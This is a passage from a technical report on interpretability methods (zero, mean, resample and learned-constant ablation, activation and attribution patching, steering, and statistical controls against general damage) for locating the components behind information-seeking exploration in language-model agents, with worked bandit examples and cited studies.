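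Mean ablation is the better default for finding an information bonus, but it can miss a source of decision noise. A component with nearly the same output on every prompt might still consistently narrow the gap between the logits, and mean ablation would leave that effect intact. Zero ablation would reveal the effect, along with any side effects of zeroing. Zero is also a sensible replacement for a neuron or learned feature that is inactive on most prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, recommends zero ablation when no contrasting pair of prompts is available, but warns about unnatural activity.

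### Resampling and learned constants

Resample ablation gives the component the activity it had on another prompt, drawn at random from the same set:

$$a(x) \rightarrow a(x'), \qquad x' \sim D$$

This removes the same information as using the mean, but the replacement is always a value that the component produces. The mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, if a head outputs one pattern when A is less familiar and a quite different one when B is, the midpoint between them might be meaningless to later layers.

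However, resampling introduces its own randomness. In the example, a replacement from a random unequal game adds 4 or 2 regardless of the current record. At equal information, the agent then picks the option worth 8 points less 15.8% of the time, up from 11.9%, even though its own decision noise is unchanged. Averaging the log-odds over many replacements removes this effect.

| Replacement for the head's output | Picks the informative option at equal value | Picks the option worth 8 points less at equal information |
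|---|---|---|
| None (intact agent) | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| Zero | 0.500 | 0.369 |
| Mean over balanced prompts | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Output from a random unequal game | 0.500 | 0.158 |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or combine signals that never occurred together in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that leaves the model's output as close as possible to the original:

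$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. They call this optimal ablation. Like the mean, it carries no information about the current prompt, and it leaves whatever constant contribution best preserves the model's behaviour.

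Li and Janson compared four ablation operators on GPT-2 small, which had to name the recipient in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. For the median component, replacing its activity with a learned constant caused 11% as much damage as zeroing it, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. All four operators remove the same information, so the extra damage must come from what the replacement values add.

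They also ranked components by counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on a matched prompt with different names. Rankings from the learned constant correlated with the counterfactual rankings at 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.59 for zero. For this task at least, choosing between zero and the mean matters more than choosing between the mean and resampling.

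Learning a constant requires an optimisation for every component, which is worthwhile when the experimenter wants to show that a component matters even under the least disruptive replacement. Its advantage is less clear in other tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, used several ablation operators to choose which connections in a network to keep. On the recipient task in GPT-2, the selected connections had an error of 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with learned constants, where 0 means a perfect match to the full model's behaviour. The comparison favours counterfactual ablation because the benchmark also uses it for scoring. Mueller and colleagues also learned their constants with a procedure that takes less compute than the original one.

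In the exploration example, the learned constant would equal the mean, 3, if the prompts were balanced. Using it as the replacement would therefore also fail to reveal the effect of a component that makes all choices noisier through a constant output.

### Removing a direction

A head or a layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, and removing all of it can impair the reading of rewards as well as the bonus. If the experimenter has found a direction $v$ that seems to represent uncertainty about an arm, they can remove only that, by projecting it out:

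$$a(x) \rightarrow a(x) - (v^\top a(x))\, v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $v^\top a(x)$ is the amount of activity along $v$. Activity at right angles to $v$ does not change.

Projecting out is zero ablation along one direction, so it has the same problem with constants. If the activity along $v$ is $3 + \Delta U$, the projection removes the 3 as well as $\Delta U$. Subtracting $(v^\top a(x) - m)\,v$ instead, where $m$ is the average activity along $v$, removes only the variation around that average. In a transformer, later layers may write the removed information back into the residual stream, so some experimenters repeat the projection at every layer. This gives a stronger test of whether the model needs the information, but it no longer shows where the information comes from.

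The usefulness of this operator depends on the choice of direction $v$. If the model also represents uncertainty along other directions, the behaviour persists after the ablation. If $v$ carries reward as well as uncertainty, the ablation damages both. The operator is most useful after ablation of whole components has narrowed the search.

### Lesioning and silencing recurrent units

In a recurrent agent, a unit affects both the current choice and the hidden state that the agent uses for later choices. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) separated these effects in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, using agents with 128 recurrent units. Some agents had to judge which of two signals lasted longer, and others had to remember a signal during a delay and then choose the alternative.

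Lesioning a unit meant holding its activity at zero at every time step while the rest of the network ran. The loss then spread to other units through the recurrent connections. Silencing a unit meant recording a normal run, then feeding the recorded activity back in at each step with only that unit set to zero, so that its absence could affect the output but not the other units.

Many more units had to be silenced than lesioned before performance fell. The units therefore contributed mostly through the network's changing state over time rather than directly to the output. Lesioning units that seemed to encode elapsed time, which Lin and colleagues had identified from their activity, did no more harm than lesioning randomly chosen ones.

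Suppose a bandit agent has a unit whose activity tracks how many times the agent has pulled arm A. Lesioning the unit tests whether the agent needs it at any point in the game, including to build up the count. Silencing it only at the first free choice tests whether the output layer uses it at that moment. If only the lesion reduces the information bonus, the unit may help maintain the count without providing the bonus. An LSTM unit also has an internal memory separate from its output, so the experimenter has to decide whether to clamp one or both.

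### Direct, indirect and total effects

A similar question arises in transformers within a single prompt, because a head can affect the logits directly or through later heads and neurons. The total effect of an ablation is the change in log-odds when all later components recompute their outputs. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter fixes every later component's output at its value from the intact run, so that the ablation reaches the logits only through the residual stream. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

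Suppose ablating an early head lowers the log-odds of the less familiar arm by 0.9, but by only 0.2 when we hold the later components at their outputs from the unablated run. The direct effect is then 0.2 and the indirect effect 0.7. A head that counts pulls would probably have a mostly indirect effect like this, because some later component has to turn the counts into a preference. If later components compensate for part of the loss, the total effect can be smaller than the direct one.

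The terms vary between papers. Mueller and colleagues, like many others, use "indirect effect" for the whole change in output when a component's activity is replaced with its activity from another prompt. The name refers to the prompt's effect on the answer, which passes indirectly through the component. In this report, that quantity is the component's total effect.

A head can influence later heads by changing what information they copy or which positions they copy it from. A full head ablation disturbs both. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter records where every head attends in the intact run and forces the later heads to attend to the same positions after the ablation. If the full ablation removes the information bonus and the pattern-preserving one does not, the head's role is to direct where later heads attend, for instance to the entries for the less familiar arm.

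Path patching narrows this down further by letting a replacement reach only one chosen later component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example that requires it. Head 1 may affect the output only through head 2, or it may affect the output directly while head 2 amplifies the signal. Replacing the activity of either whole head gives the same results in both cases. Replacing only what head 1 sends directly to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only if that direct connection exists.

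### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over ablation in most situations. A head that handles English, numbers and the list of pulls will seem important under ablation if any of these matters for the answer. If two prompts differ only in the number of choices left, patching between them can reveal only components whose activity depends on that number.

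For exploration, the most useful pair of prompts is a bandit game with six free choices left and the same game with one left. Both prompts show one pull of machine A and three pulls of machine B, with equal average payouts. They differ by only one digit, so their tokens line up. The experiment then has five steps.

1. Run the model on the six-choice prompt, called the clean prompt, and save the activity of every component.
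2. Run it on the one-choice prompt, called the corrupted prompt, and record the log-odds of A, the less familiar machine.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's activity with its saved value from the clean run.
4. Read the new log-odds of A.
5. Repeat for each component and for many pairs of prompts, with A and B each the less familiar machine in half of them.

The recovery score expresses the result as a share of the difference between the two prompts:

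$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the log-odds of A are 1.0 on the clean prompt, 0.2 on the corrupted prompt and 0.6 after the patch, the recovery is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The patch has restored half of the effect of having more choices left. Recovery can be below 0 or above 1, because some components counteract the effect.

The score is unreliable when the model barely responds to the difference between the prompts. With clean log-odds of 0.25 and corrupted log-odds of 0.20, a change of 0.1 from any cause gives a recovery of 2. Averaging the numerator and denominator over all pairs before dividing makes such inflated scores less likely. If the average difference is near zero, as it might be for Centaur in its own play, the experiment can't be done with that pair.

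The same score works for sensitivity to points. Suppose a regression over many records gives a slope of 0.25 per point in one-choice games and 0.125 in six-choice games. When the experimenter patches a component from six-choice games into one-choice games, the slope is 0.20. The recovery is (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.25 − 0.125) = 0.4. An experimenter who patched only prompts with equal averages would miss this effect.

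A second kind of pair changes which machine is less familiar, without moving any payout, by swapping the names A and B throughout the record. It should reveal the components that track familiarity, but it will also reveal those that link names to payouts.

Name-swapped pairs need more caution because the preference reverses between the two prompts. If A's log-odds are 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a patch that destroys all preference brings them to 0, a recovery of 0.5, even though the patch has transferred nothing about familiarity. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and suggest checking the individual logits as well as their difference. The horizon pair is safer because the log-odds are positive on both prompts. Destroying all preference would bring them from 0.2 to 0, a recovery of −0.25.

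### Necessity and sufficiency

The experiment above is an example of denoising, which puts clean activity into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse. It puts a component's one-choice activity into the six-choice run to test whether the component's normal activity is necessary for the stronger information bonus. If the log-odds of A then fall from 1.0 to 0.6, noising the component has removed half of the effect.

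Noising and denoising often give different results. Suppose a model adds an information bonus only when one head signals that many choices are left and another signals that A is unfamiliar. If the corrupted prompt changes both facts, denoising either head alone does not restore the bonus, because the other signal is still missing. Noising either head removes the bonus, so noising identifies both.

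Now suppose two heads both signal that A is unfamiliar, and either signal is enough to produce the bonus. Noising either head alone has no effect because the other still works, so an experimenter might conclude that neither matters. But denoising either one restores the bonus.

Denoising is easier to interpret when the two prompts in a pair differ in only one fact. In the horizon pair, the head that signals familiarity behaves the same way on both prompts, so restoring the head that signals the horizon can be enough. For the same reason, the horizon pair won't reveal the familiarity head, however important that head is.

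A component can have a recovery of 1 without computing the information bonus. In the clean run, a late head receives input from every earlier component, so its saved activity already reflects their computations. Patching that head can restore the whole effect even if it only passes the result on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a successful denoising patch as finding a cross-section of the mechanism. To find the other parts, the experimenter has to patch earlier components or individual paths.

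*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when patching a component changes the output, this shows only that the component is one way to control the behaviour, since other pathways might do the same. Showing that the component is necessary requires knowing what would have happened on a particular input without it, which depends on what else the experimenter holds fixed. The paper still endorses testing in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap between control and necessity. A noising result can therefore support a limited claim, such as that the bonus on these prompts depends on this head when the rest of the network runs as usual.

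### When gradients give the wrong ranking

Patching every component separately takes one run per component for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output would respond to small changes inside the network. The estimate for one component is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

where $M$ is the score of interest, such as the log-odds of A, $\nabla_a M$ is its gradient with respect to the component's activity, and $\delta$ is the change in activity that the patch would make.

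A gradient estimate of a patch's effect assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate as the component's activity changes. If a later step squares that activity and the patch raises it from 1 to 3, the true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and the activity rises by 2, so the gradient estimate is only 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched component itself is a poor guide, and corrections based on it made the estimates worse. They add a second-order term that takes the whole downstream network into account:

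$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. In the squaring example, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which gives the correct total of 8.

On the recipient task in GPT-2, uncorrected attribution patching underestimated the effect of a head that detects repeated names by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th under real patching but 27th under attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, an experimenter who followed up only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

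The correction can fail when the patch changes a component's activity greatly. On the same task in Pythia-410M, another small language model, the correction raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. In Llama-3.1-8B, using five steps reduced the error from 20% to 4% on the recipient task, but only from 53% to 49% on a test of factual knowledge.

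Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second-order term, relative to the first estimate, to flag unreliable results. At their suggested threshold on Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The check takes little compute and works as a warning, but it does not replace the real measurement.

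Nobody knows how large these errors are for exploration, since Zhang and Wang tested other tasks. Attribution patching is hardly needed for a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each one directly takes only 144 extra runs per pair. For a larger model, attribution patching can produce a shortlist, but the experimenter should then directly patch the shortlisted heads and some heads with low gradient-based rankings.

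### Patches that wake an unused pathway

Instead of a whole component, the experimenter can patch one direction $v$ within it. Let $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{corrupted}}$ be the amounts of activity along $v$ on the two prompts. The patched activity is then

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{corrupted}} + (p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}})\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the model's answer as intended even if the model does not normally use $v$ for that purpose. They call the result an interpretability illusion.

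A hypothetical layer's activity has two coordinates. The first is 1 on six-choice prompts and −1 on one-choice prompts, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on both kinds of prompt, although later components would favour the less familiar option if it became positive. The layer's activity is therefore (1, 0) on the clean six-choice prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one-choice prompt, and the layer contributes nothing to the behaviour.

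If $v$ instead points halfway between the two coordinates, at (0.71, 0.71), the activity along $v$ is 0.71 on the clean prompt and −0.71 on the corrupted one, a difference of 1.41. Adding 1.41 times $v$ to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate, and the model favours the less familiar option as though it had six choices left. The difference between the prompts comes from the first coordinate, which the model does not read, but the output changes because of the second, which is otherwise unused.

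Projecting out $v$ is just as misleading. It turns the clean activity of (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). If a negative second coordinate causes later components to make the model avoid the less familiar option, the ablation will seem to show that the model's information bonus depends on $v$.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small's recipient task. An automated search found an effective direction in a layer of neurons that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. Such searches are especially prone to this error because they select whichever direction changes the answer most. Directions in the residual stream seem less prone to it, and Makelov and colleagues found one there that held up in further tests.

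Patching the whole layer is a useful check. If a patch along $v$ works but the whole-layer patch does nothing, the result is suspicious. This happens in the example, where the whole-layer patch turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and has no effect. The experimenter can also split $v$ into the part that later weights pass on and the part they ignore, and patch along each separately. In the example, neither of these patches works alone.

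The term "illusion" depends on how one interprets the algebra. The same layer can be described as having two directions that both represent the horizon and normally cancel each other out, in which case the patch reveals a real representation by disrupting the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because almost every layer of neurons between two communicating components would then need such a pair. Under either interpretation, the patch doesn't show that the layer produces the information bonus in normal use.

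### Heads that pass other tests but do not transfer

There is persuasive evidence that a head holds information for the model to use if ablating the head impairs the behaviour, the information can be read from the head's activity, and restoring the original activity repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a fourth test, which is whether the head's activity produces the same computation in a different prompt.

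In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five selected attention heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. The task could be read from the heads' activity. Restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt reversed 82% of the effect of ablating it.

Quirke then moved that head's activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Activity from a control prompt that also required subtraction raised it by 1.338. The apparent transfer of addition was therefore part of a broader effect, in which the head carried something general about the prompt that made several answers more likely.

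No head or set of heads that passed the first three tests and went on to the fourth showed a clean transfer. They came from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The models may still have a portable representation of the task. Quirke's method could detect a known task signal in Qwen when the prompt left the task open, where the signal raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Components other than the tested heads might also carry such a representation.

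To run the equivalent test for exploration, an experimenter would patch a head's activity from a six-choice game into a one-choice game with different payouts. For comparison, they would also patch in activity from another one-choice game. If both patches raise the log-odds of the less familiar machine equally, the head does not carry the number of choices left. Using source games in which the model prefers the same machine as in the target game would help rule out a head that only carries a preference for one name.

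A head that fails this test may still be necessary for the information bonus. It might combine the number of choices left with the particular record the model is processing, which would make its activity usable only with that record. The experimenter could then conclude that the bonus depends on the head, but not that the head stores the horizon in a form the model can use elsewhere.

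## Controls that rule out general damage

Removing enough of a network will usually make its choices more uniform, even with carefully chosen replacement values. A model needs many components to turn a record of payouts into a gap between two logits, and the gap tends to shrink as more of them are removed. If an ablation cut every gap to a tenth, the example agent from the earlier sections would pick the informative option 52.5% of the time at equal value, down from 73.1%. Its rate of picking the option worth 8 points less would rise from 11.9% to 45.0%. An experimenter could report the first change as a loss of directed exploration and the second as a gain in random exploration, even though general damage caused both.

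### Checking the intervention itself

A programming error can produce a large effect by itself. A simple check is to replace a component's activity with its own activity from the same run, which should leave the model's output unchanged apart from rounding. If the output does change, the code is altering something else, perhaps because it writes to the wrong token position.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an error that this check would miss. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer multiplies the outputs of its 12 heads by a matrix that mixes them, then returns the result. An existing script was meant to remove one head by zeroing a twelfth of the returned vector, but the heads were already mixed by then, so it removed part of every head's contribution. The script would still have passed the check, because writing that twelfth back unchanged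 would have left the output the same.

The correct method zeroes the head's output before the mixing. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang's code therefore also checks that the ablation zeroes only the chosen head's values, and that the output returns to normal when the ablation is switched off.

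### Selecting on one set of games and testing on another

When an experimenter measures 144 heads and picks the one with the largest effect, the choice partly reflects noise. Suppose no head affects the information bonus, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.1 in log-odds. The largest of the 144 measured effects will still be about 0.26 on average, but the same head's expected measured effect on new games is zero.

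Huang selected five heads using half of 200 prompts that required GPT-2 small to repeat a word, then measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average in that second half, so the selection did not create the effect. An experimenter who also tunes the strength of an intervention needs a third set of prompts. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, used one set of maths problems to choose attention heads, another 300 problems to choose the layers and the strength, and the test problems only for the final measurement. In a bandit study, the held-out games should have new option names as well as new payouts, because otherwise a head that responds to one name could pass the held-out test.

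A repeatable ablation effect does not show what a head is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. Some heads in such a network will affect the output more than others, and the same heads will do so on new prompts.

### Random components

Ablating random components shows whether the selected ones do more harm than others would, but it is a weak control if only the amount removed is matched. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), targeted lesions of one group of attention weights cut the length of Gemma-3-1B's responses from 27.4 to 2.9, while random lesions matched for the amount removed left it at 27.3. The amount removed therefore did not cause the collapse. But such a collapse is itself general damage, so an ablation can easily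 do more harm than its random controls without being specific to any behaviour.

The random components should also come from the same layers as the selected ones, because early heads feed everything after them. Four of Huang's five selected heads were in the first two layers. Random heads had an average effect of 0.029 when drawn from the whole model and 0.051 when drawn from the same layers, both far below the selected heads' 0.412. Huang excluded the selected heads from the same-layer draws so that none could serve as its own control.

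Heads also differ in how much they write to the residual stream. The experimenter can measure how far each ablation moves the residual stream on unrelated prompts, then choose random sets of heads whose ablation moves it about as far as the targeted ablation does. Matching on the change in exploratory choices would remove the effect under test.

A single random set of components is not enough of a control, because random sets can differ widely in their effects. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) forced sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, to attend to one part of an image and scored how far the answer followed. Random sets matched for layer scored from −0.34 to 0.84, while the best of the 12 selected sets scored 0.173. Two earlier studies had each compared their heads with only one random set, whose score could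 have fallen anywhere in a similar range.

To test whether the model needed the heads, Kadir and Sonntag also blocked them from attending to the image. Two selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 of their random sets, which averaged about zero. To check that the score did not just measure damage, they tried lesions that should harm the model generally, including whole layers and random sets of 400 heads. None scored above 0.025. Before attributing the information bonus to a head, an experimenter studying exploration can run the same kind of check by ablating large random sets of heads and seeing how much the estimated bonus changes.

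### The random-set test

If $k$ of $N$ random sets have at least as large an effect as the selected set, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the selected set itself. If that set were no different from the random sets, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $N + 1$ sets. Suppose ablating five selected heads lowers the sensitivity to information by 0.6, and 3 of 99 random sets lower it by at least as much. Then $p$ = 4/100 = 0.04. If none of the 99 do, $p$ is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 random sets. The smallest value is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.001 with 1,000.

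The test has to use games that were not used to select the heads. If a set's score is the average of its heads' separate effects, the top five heads outscore every other set of five on the selection games, so $p$ is as small as possible whatever the heads do.

Even on new games, a small $p$ shows only that these heads matter more than most. A better test subtracts the effect on a control task from the effect on exploration, then compares this difference with the same difference for the random sets. Huang did this with word copying and simple addition. Ablating the five heads had affected copying more than ablating any of the 1,000 random sets ($p$ = 0.001), but for the difference between copying and addition, $p$ was 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger run with 500 examples. The heads clearly affected copying, but much of their effect may have been general.

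### Correcting for many heads

Screening all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.05 would give about seven false positives even if no head mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.00035. A random-set test needs at least 2,879 random sets to reach a $p$ that small. Tests of single heads can't reach it because each head has only 143 others to compare with, so the smallest possible $p$ is 0.007. If the comparison is limited to the 11 other heads in the same layer, the minimum is 0.083.

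It makes more sense to screen all the heads on one set of games and test a shortlist on another. With five heads on the shortlist, the significance threshold for each is 0.01. If the experimenter ablates all five together as a single test, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary.

Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest $p$ by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With 20 random sets per test, the smallest possible $p$ after correction would have been 0.57. For two of the selected sets they drew 250 random sets instead, which lowered the smallest possible $p$ to 0.004 before correction and 0.048 after.

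### Tests of other abilities

The most informative control tasks are those closest to the behaviour in question. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ablation of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points on GSM8K but by only 1.0 on general tasks. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. Accuracy on plain arithmetic fell by 60.2 points when the chosen heads were ablated, so they more likely serve arithmetic, which word problems require. Without the arithmetic result, the heads would have seemed specialised for word problems.

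The abilities closest to exploration are reading rewards and counting pulls. The experimenter can show the ablated model the same record and ask which machine has paid more on average, or which the model has pulled less often. The experimenter can also test arithmetic by giving the model sums with similar numbers outside the game, and test whether it still follows instructions by asking it to name whichever machine the prompt lists first.

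Control tasks matter most for claims about decision noise, because general damage and extra noise both make the model's choice probabilities more even. Suppose an ablation halves the model's sensitivity to points and to information. If it also halves the log-odds of the correct answer when the model is asked which machine paid more and when it does sums, the model has become less certain in general. If those log-odds don't change, the ablation has evened out only the choice probabilities, and decision noise becomes a much better explanation.

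An ablation that removes only the information bonus may still reflect general damage, because the bonus may be more fragile than the use of payouts. If so, random lesions should also weaken the bonus first. A double dissociation, in which a second ablation impairs the use of payouts but spares the bonus, is a stronger test because the bonus's fragility can't explain the second result.

A control task must also be able to reveal damage. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so its accuracy could not fall. It scored 99.5% on word copying, where it could lose a lot of confidence without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer can still change in both cases, but a task the model can't do is a poor test of whether an ablation has spared an ability.

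### Random directions

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. The usual control adds a random vector of the same length, to test whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction that separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding it at layer 18 while the model answered English prompts produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. But in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, random vectors also shifted the language somewhat, so the control has to use the same model and layer as the real intervention.

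A random direction is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to most directions the model uses. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The other takes the differences between paired prompts that produced the real direction and flips their signs at random before averaging them. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matches random directions by how much they disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts. The real directions shifted behaviour as intended by 0.124 on average, while all the controls had effects near zero.

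When the experimenter removes a direction rather than adding one, the control ablation should match the tested ablation in how much it changes the activations, not in the length of the direction vector. Projecting out a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically removes a component only about 2% as long as the activation, while projecting out a direction along which the activations vary strongly may remove far more.

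In COMPASS, Dutta and colleagues calculated a direction for each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, which was the difference between the head's average activity on maths problems the model answered correctly and on those it got wrong. Adding these directions to eight selected heads made the model work through problems that it would otherwise have answered immediately. As controls, they varied both the heads and the direction. The unsteered model scored 40.8% on the 500 test problems.

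| Heads steered | Correctness direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eight selected heads | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 41.1% | not tested |

Accuracy rose only with the selected heads and the correctness direction together. The missing combination, random heads with a random direction, would help explain why the random direction lowered accuracy slightly. A score of 39.7% there too would suggest that a random direction lowers accuracy whichever heads it is applied to, while 40.8% would suggest that the selected heads are unusually sensitive.

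The gain is only 21 problems out of 500, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The random heads may also have received a weaker intervention in total, because the selection favours heads whose shift has a large effect on the output, and Dutta and colleagues moved every head by the same number of its own standard deviations.

Reversing the steering direction gave stronger evidence against general damage. The model scored 65.0% on GSM8K without steering, 82.9% with steering, and 46.8% with the direction reversed. General damage would be unlikely to improve accuracy. An experimenter could similarly test whether adding a direction raises the information bonus and subtracting it lowers the bonus.

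### Dose-response curves

If a component provides the information bonus, removing more of its output should change the agent's behaviour gradually. Suppose one head supplies the worked agent's whole bonus, and the experimenter halves the head's variation around its mean. The agent then picks the informative option 62.2% of the time when the options have equal value, and still picks the option worth 8 points less 11.9% of the time. General damage that halved every logit gap would also give 62.2%, but would raise the second figure to 26.9%. Damage is also the better explanation if behaviour changes only after the experimenter removes much of the output, and the agent then fails at reading rewards and arithmetic too.

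The dose can also be the number of heads ablated. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people and language models about everyday situations, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. They ranked the heads of Gemma-4-12B by whether each responded more to a problem's content, such as the object involved, or to its abstract relations. They then zeroed increasing numbers of heads from either end of the ranking, up to half the heads in the model. At each size, they also zeroed five random sets of heads from outside both groups. They measured how well the model's answers still tracked people's accuracy.

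Removing even a few content heads weakened the match with people, while removing the abstraction heads did less harm than removing random ones. The number of heads removed can't explain this difference. The pattern also held across 15 models taken together, and it appeared again in Gemma on new problems that differed only in content.

The content heads tended to be in earlier layers and the random sets were not matched for layer, so part of the difference may come from depth. The random control also can't work as described for lesions that remove more than a third of the model's heads. The two target groups come from opposite ends of one ranking, so together they contain twice as many heads as each lesion removes, which leaves too few other heads to form a random set of the same size. The results for small lesions are therefore the most convincing.

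Very strong interventions can hide a real difference or create a false one. Kadir and Sonntag found that none of their selected sets steered better than random ones at the usual strength, but a pilot at a weaker strength suggested that several did. In Srivastav's experiments, steering the final layer produced almost entirely Chinese text, but the text tended to collapse into repetition. Someone measuring only the intended effect would have counted this as a success.

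### Positive controls

When an intervention has no effect, the experimenter needs evidence that this kind of intervention could have changed the model's choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. From the model's activity over its last dozen reasoning tokens, they could predict fairly well how firmly it favoured one move over the others. They then steered that activity along a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal length.

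The model may not use this direction to choose its moves, the push may have been too weak, or adding a single direction may never control the move at that point. Okcu and colleagues had no direction that they knew could steer this model, so they could not tell these possibilities apart, and they do not claim that the model ignores the information.

Replacing all the activity over those tokens with activity from a different decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The activity can therefore influence the move, but replacing all of it is a much larger intervention than editing one direction and gives little evidence about whether one direction would be enough. Skipping an attention or neuron block didn't target any particular move, but it changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases. If the only measure were how often the move changed, this disruption would rank above every targeted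 edit to the activations.

The experimenter can steer a bandit model's final layer along the direction that separates the two option names, which should change the choice. They can also ablate components that carry the payouts and check that sensitivity to points falls. Claims that an ablation spared some ability need the same support. If no ablation lowers the score on the reward-reading test, an unchanged score is not good evidence that the model still reads rewards normally.

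### Replication over prompts, seeds and models

Huang repeated the full analysis and got identical numbers. This confirms that the code is reliable, but testing whether the finding holds more widely requires new wordings and new games. Experimenters using small recurrent agents should also train several from different random seeds and ablate all of them, since each may have learned a different solution.

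Heads in different models do not correspond one to one, so the experimenter has to repeat the selection in each model, and the results can differ considerably. The heads that Huang selected in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, affected copying more specifically than random heads did ($p$ = 0.001), but those selected in GPT-2 small did not. Kadir and Sonntag's score for one selected set fell from 0.126 to 0.054 and 0.029 when they repeated the procedure in two related models, though both new sets still scored higher than all 20 of their random controls.

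### Judging a published claim

A reader can ask the following about a study that attributes exploration to a component:

- Did the researchers select the component on one set of games and test it on another?
- Did they compare it with many random components from the same layers that disturb the activations about as much, and correct for the number of tests?
- Did they measure sensitivity to points separately from sensitivity to information?
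- Can the ablated model still read rewards, count pulls and do sums, on tests that could have revealed a loss?
- Does the effect appear at doses that leave those abilities intact?
- If an intervention had no effect, did a similar one change the choice?
- Does the result hold with other prompts, training seeds and models?

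## Tracing information-seeking choices to components

An ablation can pass every control for general damage and still reveal little about information seeking. A model may choose the less familiar slot machine because it has detected how little information it has about that machine. It may also be following an instruction to try everything, or avoiding the machine it named last time. To rule out these last two explanations, the experimenter has to vary how much information the model has and hold everything else fixed. Researchers have found components that control requests for help, tool calls and changes of topic, all of which resemble information seeking, but their experiments mostly varied something other than the information the model had.

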